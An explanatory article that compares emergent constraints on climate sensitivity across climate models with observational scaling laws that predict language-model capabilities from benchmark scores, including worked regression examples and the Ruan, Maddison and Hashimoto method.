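# Emergent constraints in climate science and observational scaling laws for AI capabilities

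## Predicting what cannot yet be observed from a population of models

An emergent constraint is a way of estimating something about the future climate that nobody can measure yet. Researchers take a few dozen computer models of the Earth and look for a property of today's climate that rises and falls with the future quantity from one model to the next. They then measure that property on the real planet and use the relationship across models to estimate the future quantity. AI researchers now do something very similar with language models when they fit an observational scaling law, a curve that predicts a capability from benchmark scores across many existing models. Climate scientists have used their method for longer, since the mid-2000s, and many of their early relationships have weakened as newer climate models came out.

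### Climate models and climate sensitivity

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice into boxes and uses equations of motion, heat and radiation to calculate how they change over time. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) puts the atmosphere of a typical recent model at about 200 by 200 by 100 boxes, or four million. With 200 boxes around the equator, each is some 200 km wide, and most clouds are far smaller. Modellers represent what happens inside a box with approximate formulas based on the box's averages, which is called parameterization. Several formulas are usually defensible, and different groups choose different ones, so a few dozen models given the same rise in carbon dioxide (CO2) warm by different amounts.

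The standard measure of that warming is equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the global average warming that follows a doubling of atmospheric CO2 once the climate has settled. Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate in 1896. In 1979 the Charney report put ECS between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave that range in 2013. Its next assessment gave a 90% range of 2 to 5°C and a best estimate of 3.0°C, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a plain-language companion to that assessment by Allan, Arias and colleagues.

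The direct experiment would be to double atmospheric CO2, hold it there and wait, but we have only one Earth to test. The warming so far, about 1.1°C since 1850, is an imperfect substitute because, according to Allan and colleagues, pollution particles have offset part of the greenhouse warming and the ocean is still responding to past increases in CO2.

Running a full climate model until it settles takes thousands of simulated years and a lot of computing, so modellers use a short cut to estimate the eventual warming. They abruptly quadruple the CO2, run the model for 150 years, and plot the planet's energy imbalance (energy coming in minus energy going out) against the warming so far. The imbalance shrinks as the planet warms, so a straight line through the yearly points, extended to where the imbalance reaches zero, gives an estimate of the eventual warming. Half of that is the estimate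 for a doubling of CO2. Nearly all published ECS values for models come from this method, which gives results that are a little low. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) cites a shortfall of 6%, and Williamson and colleagues cite a median of 17% from a different comparison.

The same bookkeeping helps to explain why models disagree. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, write the energy balance as

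R = F + λT

where R is the imbalance at the top of the atmosphere, F the extra heating from the added CO2, T the warming, and λ a negative number for how much more energy the planet sheds with each degree. At equilibrium R is zero, so ECS = −F/λ, with F taken for a doubling. Some round numbers, chosen only for illustration: a heating of 3.6 watts per square metre and a λ of −1.2 give 3 K. Weaken λ to −0.8 and the same CO2 gives 4.5 K.

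Clouds, which cover roughly two-thirds of the Earth, are the least certain part of λ. Low clouds mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, high clouds mostly trap outgoing heat, and the net effect is currently cooling. If warming thins out the low clouds, more sunlight reaches the surface and adds to the warming. The size of this effect depends on processes much smaller than a model's grid boxes, so in a model it depends on the parameterizations. Zelinka and colleagues found that cloud feedback (the extra warming or cooling from clouds changing as the planet warms) varies more between models than any other feedback and correlates strongly with ECS.

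Climate scientists run their models to a common design in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose third, fifth and sixth phases are called CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. The CMIP5 models had ECS values between 2.1 and 4.7 K, with an average of 3.3 K. In CMIP6 the lowest value was 1.8 K, the highest was 5.6 K and the average was 3.9 K. Zelinka and colleagues found that the wider spread was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.04) but the higher average was not (p = 0.16). They attribute most of the rise in the average to stronger cloud feedback, mainly from low clouds outside the tropics. *Context for interpreting equilibrium climate sensitivity and transient climate response* (2020), a review, also names clouds, along with their interactions with airborne particles, as the most likely cause of the high values and the wider range.

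This scatter makes it harder to plan for a warmer world, but it also makes emergent constraints possible, because there would be no variation to correlate if the models all gave the same results.

### Language models, benchmarks and compute

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, using a procedure that adjusts the parameters to make wrong predictions less likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests mathematical reasoning and HumanEval tests programming.

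Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the common approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

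Compute matters because error falls with it in a regular way. When a developer trains a model family, that is, models of several sizes to one recipe, the logarithm of the error falls roughly along a straight line as the logarithm of the compute rises:

log(error) ≈ β × log(compute) + α

This is an ordinary, or compute, scaling law. The slope β is negative, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. If β were −0.1, each tenfold increase would cut the error by about a fifth. (Benchmark scores cannot pass 100%, so researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve to them.) A developer can train a few small models, fit the line, and extend it to a larger model that it has not yet trained.

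α and β differ between families because some training recipes get more out of the same compute than others. Most open families come in only three to five sizes, which gives few points for fitting a line, and most researchers cannot afford to train more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with over 100 independent experts on its writing team, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Researchers therefore have reason to use existing models from many families, with their benchmark scores in place of compute.

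Some capabilities are expensive to measure even when the model is available. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This requires finding out how long people take on each task. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates the human times from models' successes and failures, so new tasks need no human timing.

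### The common form

In both fields, researchers fit a regression across a population of models, linking a predictor that someone can observe now to a target that nobody can yet observe (or afford to), and then apply the result to a new case. The table compares a climate example with one from AI.

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Population | CMIP climate models | Language models with benchmark scores and a measured time horizon |
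| Predictor | How much less sunlight low clouds reflect when the sea surface warms | A capability score pooled from many benchmarks |
| Target | ECS | METR's time horizon |
| Regression | A line from cloud response to ECS | A line from capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon |
| New case | The real Earth | A model whose time horizon nobody has measured |

The climate column describes one of the eleven constraints that Schlund and colleagues examined. The AI column comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

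Each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with the predictor on the horizontal axis and the target on the vertical axis. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear trend. Regression finds the line that is closest to the dots overall. The line's slope is how much the target changes for each unit increase in the predictor, and a residual is the vertical gap between a dot and the line.

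Five invented climate models have predictor values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and ECS values of 2.7, 2.4, 3.3, 3.4 and 4.7 K. The best-fit line is ECS = 1.8 + 0.5 × predictor, with a slope of 0.5 K per unit. At a predictor value of 4, the line gives 3.8 K but the model has 3.4 K, so its residual is −0.4 K. The correlation is 0.89, and its square, R², is 0.80, which is the share of the models' variation in ECS that the line accounts for. If satellites measured the predictor on the real Earth as 2.4, the line would give an ECS of 3.0 K, and the residuals suggest that the true value could easily be a few tenths of a degree higher or lower.

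That last step gives a good answer only if the Earth lies about as close to the line as the models do. The arithmetic doesn't establish this, because none of the five dots is the Earth.

The fit in the AI example is about as good as in the invented one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports an R² of 0.85 between the pooled score and the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 0.75 for a single benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Both figures describe models that METR had already measured, so they don't measure how well the line predicts the time horizons of other models.

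### One Earth, and a steady supply of new models

Williamson and colleagues compare climate projection with hurricane forecasting, which uses nearly the same equations for the atmosphere. Forecasters can score their models against new storms every year, learn which parameterizations do better, and improve their forecasts. Climate scientists have only one Earth, following one path, and they have to project its future now. They can check whether a relationship found in CMIP5 models also holds in CMIP6 models. A failure is evidence against the relationship, but success shows only that the newer models behave like the older ones. The Earth's actual ECS will not be available for comparison for decades at least.

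In AI the new case is usually one more model. Once a developer releases it, anyone with access can run the test and check the prediction, which climate scientists cannot do with an ECS estimate. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tests forecasting methods by using only evaluations from earlier periods to predict results in the next one. Methods that followed the trend over time clearly beat the common practice of averaging all past results with equal weight.

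The advantage is real but may not hold for predictions far ahead. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used older models as judges and points of comparison to predict how models from early 2026 would perform. On science tasks the prediction error was 0.25 when the older models dated from late 2025, 0.47 when they dated from early 2025, and 10.39 when they dated from 2023. The study also held the comparison models fixed and predicted models both older and newer than them. The error grew with distance in either direction, which suggests that the problem is the gap itself and not simply that the newest models are far stronger than the comparison set. Because this method relies on judging between models rather than on a regression over benchmark scores, the exact figures do not carry over to observational scaling laws. But they show that a method can pass its test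 half a year ahead and be useless two or three years ahead, when a developer or a government would most like to have forecasts.

### Two meanings of the AI target

So far "capability" has meant a score on a test. People who commission capability forecasts often want to know instead whether a system will be useful in real work. How much of AI's advantage remains depends on which of the two is being forecast.

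Benchmark scores are an easy target for prediction because the predictions can be checked against observed scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two effort settings as two configurations. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or multi-step jobs with software tools. For the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. A summary of the eleven with several factors did modestly better than a single general index when the prediction method was linear, and worse when it used decision trees. Zhu rightly places external economic impact outside the study's scope, since a good score on an imitation of office work does not measure that impact.

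Usefulness is harder to measure. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues from cases in several fields that systems with strong benchmark results often fail to be reliably useful. It attributes this partly to evaluators treating a convenient metric as a measure of something complex without evidence that it is one, and partly to their mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for a lasting ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorted benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) by the kinds of human work and skill they involve, and found them concentrated in areas that do not match where labour and economic value lie. This is evidence of what the tests leave out, but it does not show that a model that scores well on them would do badly elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem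 an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

Unlike ECS, usefulness can in principle be observed, by comparing how people work with and without a system. But such studies are slow, their results vary with the user and the job, and the model under study may have a successor before the results are ready. Fitting a regression to predict usefulness would require comparable measurements for dozens of models, whereas a leaderboard already provides benchmark scores for hundreds. A forecaster with a good record on benchmark scores therefore needs further argument or data before using the same line to predict usefulness.

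## How an emergent constraint is calculated

### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer century

Snow reflects much more sunlight than the ground under it. When warming melts the snow, the ground absorbs more sunlight and warms further, which melts more snow. Climate scientists call this snow albedo feedback (albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects). In the mid-2000s, climate models disagreed about the strength of this feedback by a factor of three. The disagreement mattered for regional forecasts because the feedback may account for nearly half of the warming in the models over large parts of the northern continents.

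Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, pointed out that the northern continents warm, lose snow and darken every spring, much as they are expected to under climate change. Nobody can yet measure how much the land will darken by the 22nd century, but satellites have recorded for decades how much it darkens between April and May.

They wrote the strength of the feedback as a product of three factors:

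extra sunlight absorbed per degree of warming = incoming sunlight × (change in the planet's albedo per unit change in surface albedo) × (fall in surface albedo per degree of warming)

The incoming sunlight is a constant. A given change in surface albedo changes the planet's albedo, as seen from space, by about half as much, and most of the models agreed on this middle factor to within 10%. Nearly all of the disagreement came from the fall in surface albedo per degree of warming, so Hall and Qu compared only that.

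They calculated it twice for each of 17 models. For the seasonal value, they took the change in average albedo from April to May over land north of 30°N in the simulated 20th century and divided it by the change in temperature. For example, a model whose land albedo drops from 30% to 24% while the land warms by 6 K would have a value of −1% per degree. For the long-term value, they divided the change in average April albedo between the 20th and 22nd centuries by the change in average April temperature.

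Across the 17 models, the two values had an R² of 0.92 (a correlation of about 0.96), and the best-fit line had a slope of nearly one. A model's spring behaviour therefore predicted the size of its long-term response with almost no conversion.

Hall and Qu explain this by the fact that a snowpack adjusts to temperature almost at once. The snow cover in a warm May is therefore close to what that May's temperature can sustain, and the same is true in a warmer century. Williamson and colleagues argue more generally that a fast variable stays close to balance even during short fluctuations, so its short-term and long-term responses have a nearly one-to-one relationship. For a slow variable such as the carbon stored in a forest, a hot year shows how quickly the forest gains or loses carbon. To estimate the eventual change in stored carbon, a researcher also needs to know how long the forest takes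 to reach a new balance.

A plausible reason why the models differ in the same way on both time scales is that modelling groups set different albedos for deep snow. In preliminary results, Hall and Qu found that the strength of the feedback was correlated with this albedo. If a group makes its deep snow too dark, the contrast with bare ground is too small, and the feedback is too weak both in May and in the 22nd century.

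For the real Earth, they took albedo from nearly 20 years of satellite data and temperature from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by correcting a weather model with observations. They drew the observed value as a line on their graph, with a band for its 95% statistical error, and reported where the models fell relative to it rather than a number. Three models were very close to the observed range, eleven had a significantly weaker feedback, and three had a stronger one, though none exceeded the range by more than 20%. The satellites measured albedo in a single band of visible light, and converting this to the whole spectrum adds an error that Hall and Qu could not quantify. They thought this error was unlikely to bring all the models into agreement with the observations, because the measured April-to-May drop in albedo would have to be twice the true drop for the models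 with the weakest feedback to be right.

Hall and Qu concluded that if model builders corrected the seasonal error, their projections would move closer together. They did not calculate a probability range for the real feedback. Studies of ECS usually include one, partly because their predictor is a different quantity from their target and they need a fitted line to get from one to the other.

### From a line to a probability range

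Schlund and colleagues set out the standard procedure. Each of M climate models has a predictor value x_m and a target value y_m, here its ECS. The averages over all the models are x̄ and ȳ.

The researcher starts by fitting a straight line, ŷ = a + bx, choosing a and b to make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. This has an exact solution:

b = Σ(x_m − x̄)(y_m − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x_m − x̄)²

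a = ȳ − b·x̄

Sxx measures how widely the models are spread along the horizontal axis. The line passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), so changing the slope rotates the line around that point.

Next comes the typical size of a residual, s:

s² = Σ(y_m − ŷ_m)² / (M − 2)

The divisor is M − 2 because the researcher has already used the same data to estimate two numbers, a and b. With only two models, the line would fit both perfectly, so the researcher could not estimate the scatter.

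The researcher then asks how far from the line a new case with predictor value x is likely to fall. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of this prediction is

σ²(x) = s² [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Sxx]

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the scatter of individual cases, because even if we knew the line exactly, a new case would miss it by about s. The 1/M accounts for uncertainty in the line's height, which shrinks as the number of models grows. The last term accounts for uncertainty in the slope. It is zero at the average predictor value and grows towards the edges, where an error in the slope moves the line furthest. The 1 is usually much the largest term, and it is included because the procedure treats the Earth as one more dot scattered around the line.

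So far x has been exact, but instruments give a measured value x₀ with some error σₓ. The standard assumption is that the true value follows a bell curve around x₀ with standard deviation σₓ. To combine the two uncertainties, the researcher goes through every possible true value x, takes the bell curve for ECS around the line at that x, weights it by how plausible that x is given the measurement, and adds everything up:

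P(y | x₀) = ∫ P(y | x) P(x | x₀) dx

Here P(y | x) is the bell curve centred on a + bx with variance σ²(x), and P(x | x₀) is the bell curve for the true predictor value. The result, P(y | x₀), is the constrained distribution of ECS. Schlund and colleagues work out the integral numerically, but when σ²(x) changes little over the plausible values of x, the answer is very close to a bell curve centred on a + bx₀ with variance

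σ²(x₀) + b²σₓ²

The last term is the measurement error in x, converted into degrees of warming by the slope. When the slope is steep, a small error in x becomes a large error in ECS.

### An invented example

Suppose 20 models have predictor values that average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their ECS averages 3.2 K. The fitted slope is 2 K per unit and s is 0.5 K. Satellites measure the predictor on the real Earth as 1.3 ± 0.15, where ± means one standard deviation.

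The line passes through (1.0, 3.2) with a slope of 2, so ECS = 1.2 + 2x, which gives 3.8 K at x = 1.3. Sxx is 19 × 0.3² = 1.71. The variance has four parts.

| Source of uncertainty | Formula | Variance (K²) |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of single models around the line | s² | 0.250 |
| Height of the line | s²/M | 0.013 |
| Slope of the line | s²(x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx | 0.013 |
| Measurement of the predictor | b²σₓ² | 0.090 |
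| Total | | 0.366 |

The square root of the total is 0.6 K, so the constrained estimate is 3.8 ± 0.6 K. Before the constraint, the estimate from the 20 models was 3.2 ± 0.8 K. The correlation between predictor and ECS is about 0.78.

The constraint mainly raises the estimate and cuts the standard deviation by only about a fifth. If we treat both distributions as bell curves, the 90% range goes from 1.9–4.5 K to 2.8–4.8 K, which rules out most of the low values and extends the top of the range slightly.

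The scatter of the models around the fitted line limits how much better data can narrow the estimate. Perfect satellite data would reduce the uncertainty only from ±0.6 K to ±0.53 K, and doubling the number of models while keeping the same scatter would hardly change it. With a perfect observation and many models, the share of the original spread that remains is √(1 − R²). That share is 28% in the snow example, where R² is 0.92, and 73% for a correlation (R) of 0.68, which is about as strong as the published relationships for ECS usually get.

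If the satellite error were larger, at ±0.3, it would equal the spread between models, and the constrained estimate would be 3.8 ± 0.8 K, no narrower than the original spread. Williamson and colleagues therefore require the models' range of predictor values to be large compared with the uncertainty of the observation.

### Mixing in the lower atmosphere

Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne proposed one of the best-known constraints on ECS in *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing* (2014). It concerns the layer of moist air over the ocean, one or two kilometres deep, in which low clouds form.

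Air can leave this layer in two ways. It can rise through most of the atmosphere, rain out nearly all of its water and sink back dry, or it can spread out sideways only a few kilometres up, still carrying much of its vapour. Sherwood and colleagues call the shallow route lower-tropospheric mixing. This mixing carries water out of the cloud layer, and because warmer air holds more vapour, it carries 5–7% more per degree of warming. Evaporation from the sea surface, which resupplies the layer, grows by only about 2% per degree. Drying therefore increases faster than resupply as the climate warms, so low clouds thin out and more sunlight reaches the sea. This effect should be largest in models whose mixing is already strong today.

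The models do not output the strength of this mixing directly, so Sherwood and colleagues built an index from two parts:

- S measures mixing on scales smaller than a grid box. It comes from the differences in temperature and humidity between two heights, roughly 1.5 and 3 km, in tropical regions where air is rising. If shallow mixing is strong, the air at the upper height is relatively cool and humid.
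- D measures mixing by winds that the model simulates explicitly. It is the ratio of shallow to deep overturning over part of the tropical ocean.

S and D were uncorrelated across the models (r = 0.01), which suggests that different parts of the model code control them. Each explained about a quarter of the variance in ECS among 43 models from CMIP3 and CMIP5. Their sum explained about half (r = 0.68).

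Sherwood and colleagues also tested part of the mechanism in nine models with the necessary output. When the ocean warmed by 4 K, drying of the moist layer by small-scale convection increased by 6 to 30%, while evaporation typically increased by 8%. The increase in drying was larger in models with a higher S (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.79). This supports the link between today's mixing and future drying. The link from drying to cloud loss is less certain, because they estimated its strength from studies of single models.

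To estimate S and D for the real Earth, the researchers used weather balloon data and two reanalyses. The observed S was near the middle of the models' range, and the observed D was close to the top. Together these values implied an ECS of about 4 K, with a lower limit of about 3 K. All 15 models with an ECS below 3 K had less mixing than the lowest value consistent with the observations. D is the weak point because it depends on slow vertical air movements that the researchers had to infer from reanalyses. The two reanalyses gave similar values for D, but they are based on many of the same observations.

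Sherwood and colleagues read their estimate off the observations "at face value" and did not integrate over the uncertainties. Schlund and colleagues later put the same index through the full procedure with CMIP5 models and got 3.42 ± 0.65 K, where the ± marks a 66% range. That is about half a degree lower than the original estimate, and its lower end is below 3 K. They had changed the set of models and the observations as well as the method, so nobody can tell from these two papers which change moved the estimate. It does show how far a constraint's best estimate can shift while its mechanism stays the same. (The fate of this and other cloud constraints in CMIP6 is a separate matter.)

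### An alternative to the line

Some researchers don't use a regression. Brient and Schneider (2016), in *Constraints on Climate Sensitivity from Space-Based Measurements of Low-Cloud Reflection*, used the predictor from the climate column of the earlier table, the response of low-cloud reflection to a warmer sea surface. Satellite data showed that this reflection falls by 0.96 ± 0.22% per degree (a 90% range), and across models the response had a correlation of −0.67 with ECS. They weighted each model by how well it reproduced the satellite measurements, then looked at the ECS of the models with the most weight. There were 29 models, according to Earth Magazine's *Cloud feedbacks drive climate sensitivity*. The most likely ECS was about 4.0 K, and a value below 2.3 K was very unlikely. Schlund and colleagues got 3.72 ± 0.59 K from the same predictor with the standard regression on CMIP5.

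The two methods treat poor models differently. In a regression, a model that gets the clouds badly wrong still affects the slope, and may affect it most, because models at the far ends of the horizontal axis have the most leverage. Lewis (2018), in a blog post critical of several constraints, quotes Brient and Schneider's objection that such models can produce misleadingly narrow ranges. He reports that a line he fitted after weighting the models by quality explained almost none of the variation in ECS.

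That result may not invalidate the line, because models that match the observations necessarily have similar predictor values, and a correlation weakens when the range of the predictor shrinks. A regression needs models with different errors, because the line is fitted to the spread those errors produce. Weighting instead relies on a few good models, which may agree on ECS by chance. Both methods are limited by how few models closely resemble the Earth.

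### What the procedure takes for granted

The calculation gives a tidy distribution whatever data go into it. It relies on the following assumptions but checks none of them.

- Every model counts as an independent piece of evidence. Schlund and colleagues say plainly that this is false, because modelling groups share code and submit several versions of one model. Sherwood and colleagues' 43 models include three versions from one German centre, with ECS values of 3.60, 3.44 and 3.42 K. If the 20 invented models were really worth 10, the constrained range would widen only slightly, but a strong correlation would be much more likely to arise by chance.
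- The relationship is a straight line, including in places where there are no models. In the invented example an observation of 1.9 would probably lie beyond all 20 models, yet the prediction error from the formula would rise only from 0.53 to 0.62 K. The formula allows for doubt about the slope of the line and not for the possibility that the line bends.
- The residuals follow a bell curve with the same width everywhere along the line.
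- Each model's predictor value is exact. In fact it comes from a simulation of limited length and contains some noise, for which there are corrections. The noise is small for the mixing index, since two years of simulation fix S and D to within about 0.02 of their long-term values.
- Before the measurement, all values of the predictor were equally likely. With a straight line this means that all values of ECS were equally likely too, so that 8 K was as plausible as 4 K. Schlund and colleagues chose this for simplicity and note that a broad starting assumption about the underlying processes would give somewhat lower values. If we had assumed in the invented example that the Earth's predictor was probably similar to the models' (1.0 ± 0.3), the best estimate would be 3.7 K instead of 3.8 K.
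- The observation has no bias, and its stated error is complete. Schlund and colleagues used one combination of datasets for each constraint, as the original studies had done, and expect that their ranges are too narrow for this reason.
- The researcher chose the predictor without first looking for one that correlates with ECS. The formula for the prediction error contains no allowance for a search.
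- The Earth obeys the same relationship as the models, which statisticians call exchangeability. Sherwood and colleagues concede that this could fail in their case, because nature may contain feedbacks that are missing from every model.

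## How observational scaling laws predict AI capabilities

Climate scientists usually choose the predictor for an emergent constraint because they have a physical reason to think it matters. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which benchmark should predict which ability, but they have large tables of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws in 2024 by calculating the predictor from such a table.

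### From eight benchmarks to three numbers

Their table covered 77 models from 21 families. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, plus tests of school science (ARC-C), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and ability in several languages (XWinograd).

A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so the information in the eight scores largely overlaps. Principal component analysis uses this overlap to summarize the scores in fewer numbers. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark and finds the direction in which the points spread out most. A model's position along that direction is its first principal component. The second component is its position along the direction with the most remaining spread at right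 angles to the first, and so on. Each component is a weighted sum of the eight scores.

The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among the 77 models, and the first three for about 97%. The first component is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues call it general capability, but Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it is mainly a proxy for model size. The second component emphasizes maths and coding, and the third mainly programming.

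Call the three components Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃. Ruan and colleagues assume two relationships. Within one family, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the training compute C:

Z ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

where θ and ν are different for every family. Across all families, the same three weights and one constant turn the components into the accuracy Y on a target task:

logit(Y) ≈ w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + w₃Z₃ + c

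The logit of Y is log(Y / (1 − Y)). It is 0 when the accuracy is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%, and it has no upper or lower limit. Researchers can therefore fit a straight line to the logit, and the line becomes an S-shaped curve when they convert it back to accuracy. (For tasks where guessing earns some points, Ruan and colleagues added a factor that raises the bottom of the curve, but it made no difference in most of their fits.)

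The researchers checked the first relationship in model families with a consistent training recipe and known compute, where the first component followed log(C) with an R² above 0.9. The second relationship is the observational scaling law. It assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the three components, so two models with the same components should do equally well on the target task, whoever trained them. Since the law needs only benchmark scores, researchers can apply it to models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training compute is not public.

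### Compute in units of Llama 2

The right-hand side of the law is a number with no obvious meaning, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into compute. They use Llama 2 as a yardstick, an open family from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For one family, the two relationships combine into an ordinary compute scaling law:

logit(Y) ≈ p × log₁₀(C) + q

Once p and q are fitted to the Llama 2 models, any other model's predicted logit can be converted to a value of C, called its Llama-2-equivalent compute. This is the compute needed to match that model on the task using Llama 2's training recipe.

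One of their published fits predicts GSM8K scores when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought. They left GSM8K out of the predictors for this fit. In terms of the other seven benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1, it is

logit(Y) = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

and for Llama 2, p is 2.04 and q is −5.53, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations. Putting in the scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gives a logit of 0.42 and a predicted accuracy of 60%. The equivalent compute is 10 to the power of (0.42 + 5.53) / 2.04, or about 820 units. The table compares it with two models from other families.

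| Model | Actual compute | Predicted accuracy | Llama-2-equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10²³ | 60% | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10²³ | 9% | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 69% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate for the Llama 2 model is close to its real compute, as it should be. BLOOM's recipe was about a tenth as efficient for this task, so its predicted score is what Llama 2 would reach with a tenth of BLOOM's compute. Phi-2 appears more than fifty times as efficient. Ruan and colleagues think this is partly because its developer trained it on synthetic text, and the figure leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

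The weights in such a formula are useful only for prediction. By the formula above, a model that improved only on XWinograd would get worse at school maths, which is implausible. The fit for three-digit subtraction is stranger, because its largest weight by far, 34.27, is on XWinograd, a language test. Three more points on that test, with every other score unchanged, would raise the predicted accuracy from 50% to 74%. The weight is so large because the subtraction fit gives a large weight to the third component, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the benchmarks. Principal component analysis ranks components by how much the benchmark scores vary along them, but a low-ranked component can still get a large weight when the researcher fits the target.

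### The climate counterparts

The table sets the method beside the constraint that Sherwood and colleagues built on mixing in the lower atmosphere.

| Element | Emergent constraint | Observational scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 43 climate models from CMIP3 and CMIP5 | 47 base language models |
| Close relatives within it | Versions from one modelling centre | Sizes within one family |
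| Predictor | Strength of today's mixing | Three components of the benchmark scores |
| Target | ECS | Accuracy on another task |
| Fitted curve | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
| New case | The real Earth | A stronger language model |
| How researchers measure its predictor | Weather balloons and reanalyses | Running the benchmarks |

The Earth's mixing was within the range of the climate models, but the language model that a forecaster most wants to know about is usually stronger than all the models used in the fit. The forecaster then has to extend the curve beyond those models, where an error in the slope affects the prediction most and the curve may change shape.

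### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues designed their tests to address this problem. They fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² operations) and used it to predict the other 30. They also calculated the principal components from the 47 models alone, so that the stronger models could not influence the fit. They compared the law's predictions with predictions based on training compute.

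The first targets came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Earlier researchers had called some of these tasks "emergent", meaning that small models fail at them and larger ones suddenly succeed. This use of the word is unrelated to emergent constraints. Ruan and colleagues used word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The default split made the arithmetic tasks too easy to predict because many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores, so the researchers cut the compute limit for those tasks to a quarter of the default and removed GSM8K from the predictors.

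The components predicted the stronger models' scores closely on all four tasks, and the sudden jumps turned out to be S-shaped curves of different steepness. According to the published fit, subtraction rises from 10% to 90% accuracy with about a sixfold increase in equivalent compute, so a model family whose sizes are ten times apart could go from failing to near-perfect accuracy in a single step, which would look like a jump. Word unscrambling needs about a 160-fold increase. The smallest Llama 2 scores about 9% on that curve, and the halfway point is at 13 times its compute, so the fit had to locate the rise mostly from models whose accuracy had barely begun to improve. Results were similar on two of three further tasks, but the prediction missed the actual trend on the third, transliteration into phonetic symbols. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the skills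 this task needs.

They then tested the law on agents, using AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. They used instruction-tuned models and held out the top tenth on each benchmark, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The law accurately predicted the held-out models' scores from models that scored at least 10% lower. HumanEval had the largest weight in both fits, which makes sense for agents that work through code and commands.

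When Ruan and colleagues held out the top fifth of AgentBench models, the predictions were somewhat too low. This is the weakest of the tests because the list has fewer than thirty models, and only a handful were held out. They did not compare these predictions with ones based on training compute, because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 have not published how much they used.

To predict the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning, they used the same 47 weaker models to fit one law to GSM8K scores with plain answers and another to scores with written reasoning. On the fitted curves, a model like the smallest Llama 2 scores 6% with plain answers and 17% with reasoning. At the compute of the largest Llama 2, the scores are 17% and 61%. Combining the answers from five separate attempts, called self-consistency, adds about one more point at the small size and five at the large one. The laws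 therefore predicted that written reasoning would help much more as models grew, and the larger models' scores matched the predicted curves well.

### How much better than compute?

Ruan and colleagues measured error as the average squared gap between predicted and actual accuracy. To check that their results didn't depend on a single split, they varied the share of held-out models from 60% down to 5% and summed the errors across splits. They did this for the "emergent" tasks in eight set-ups, splitting models by either compute or accuracy. In seven of the eight set-ups, three components gave much lower errors than compute or model size. The components also did better than compute throughout the GSM8K fits.

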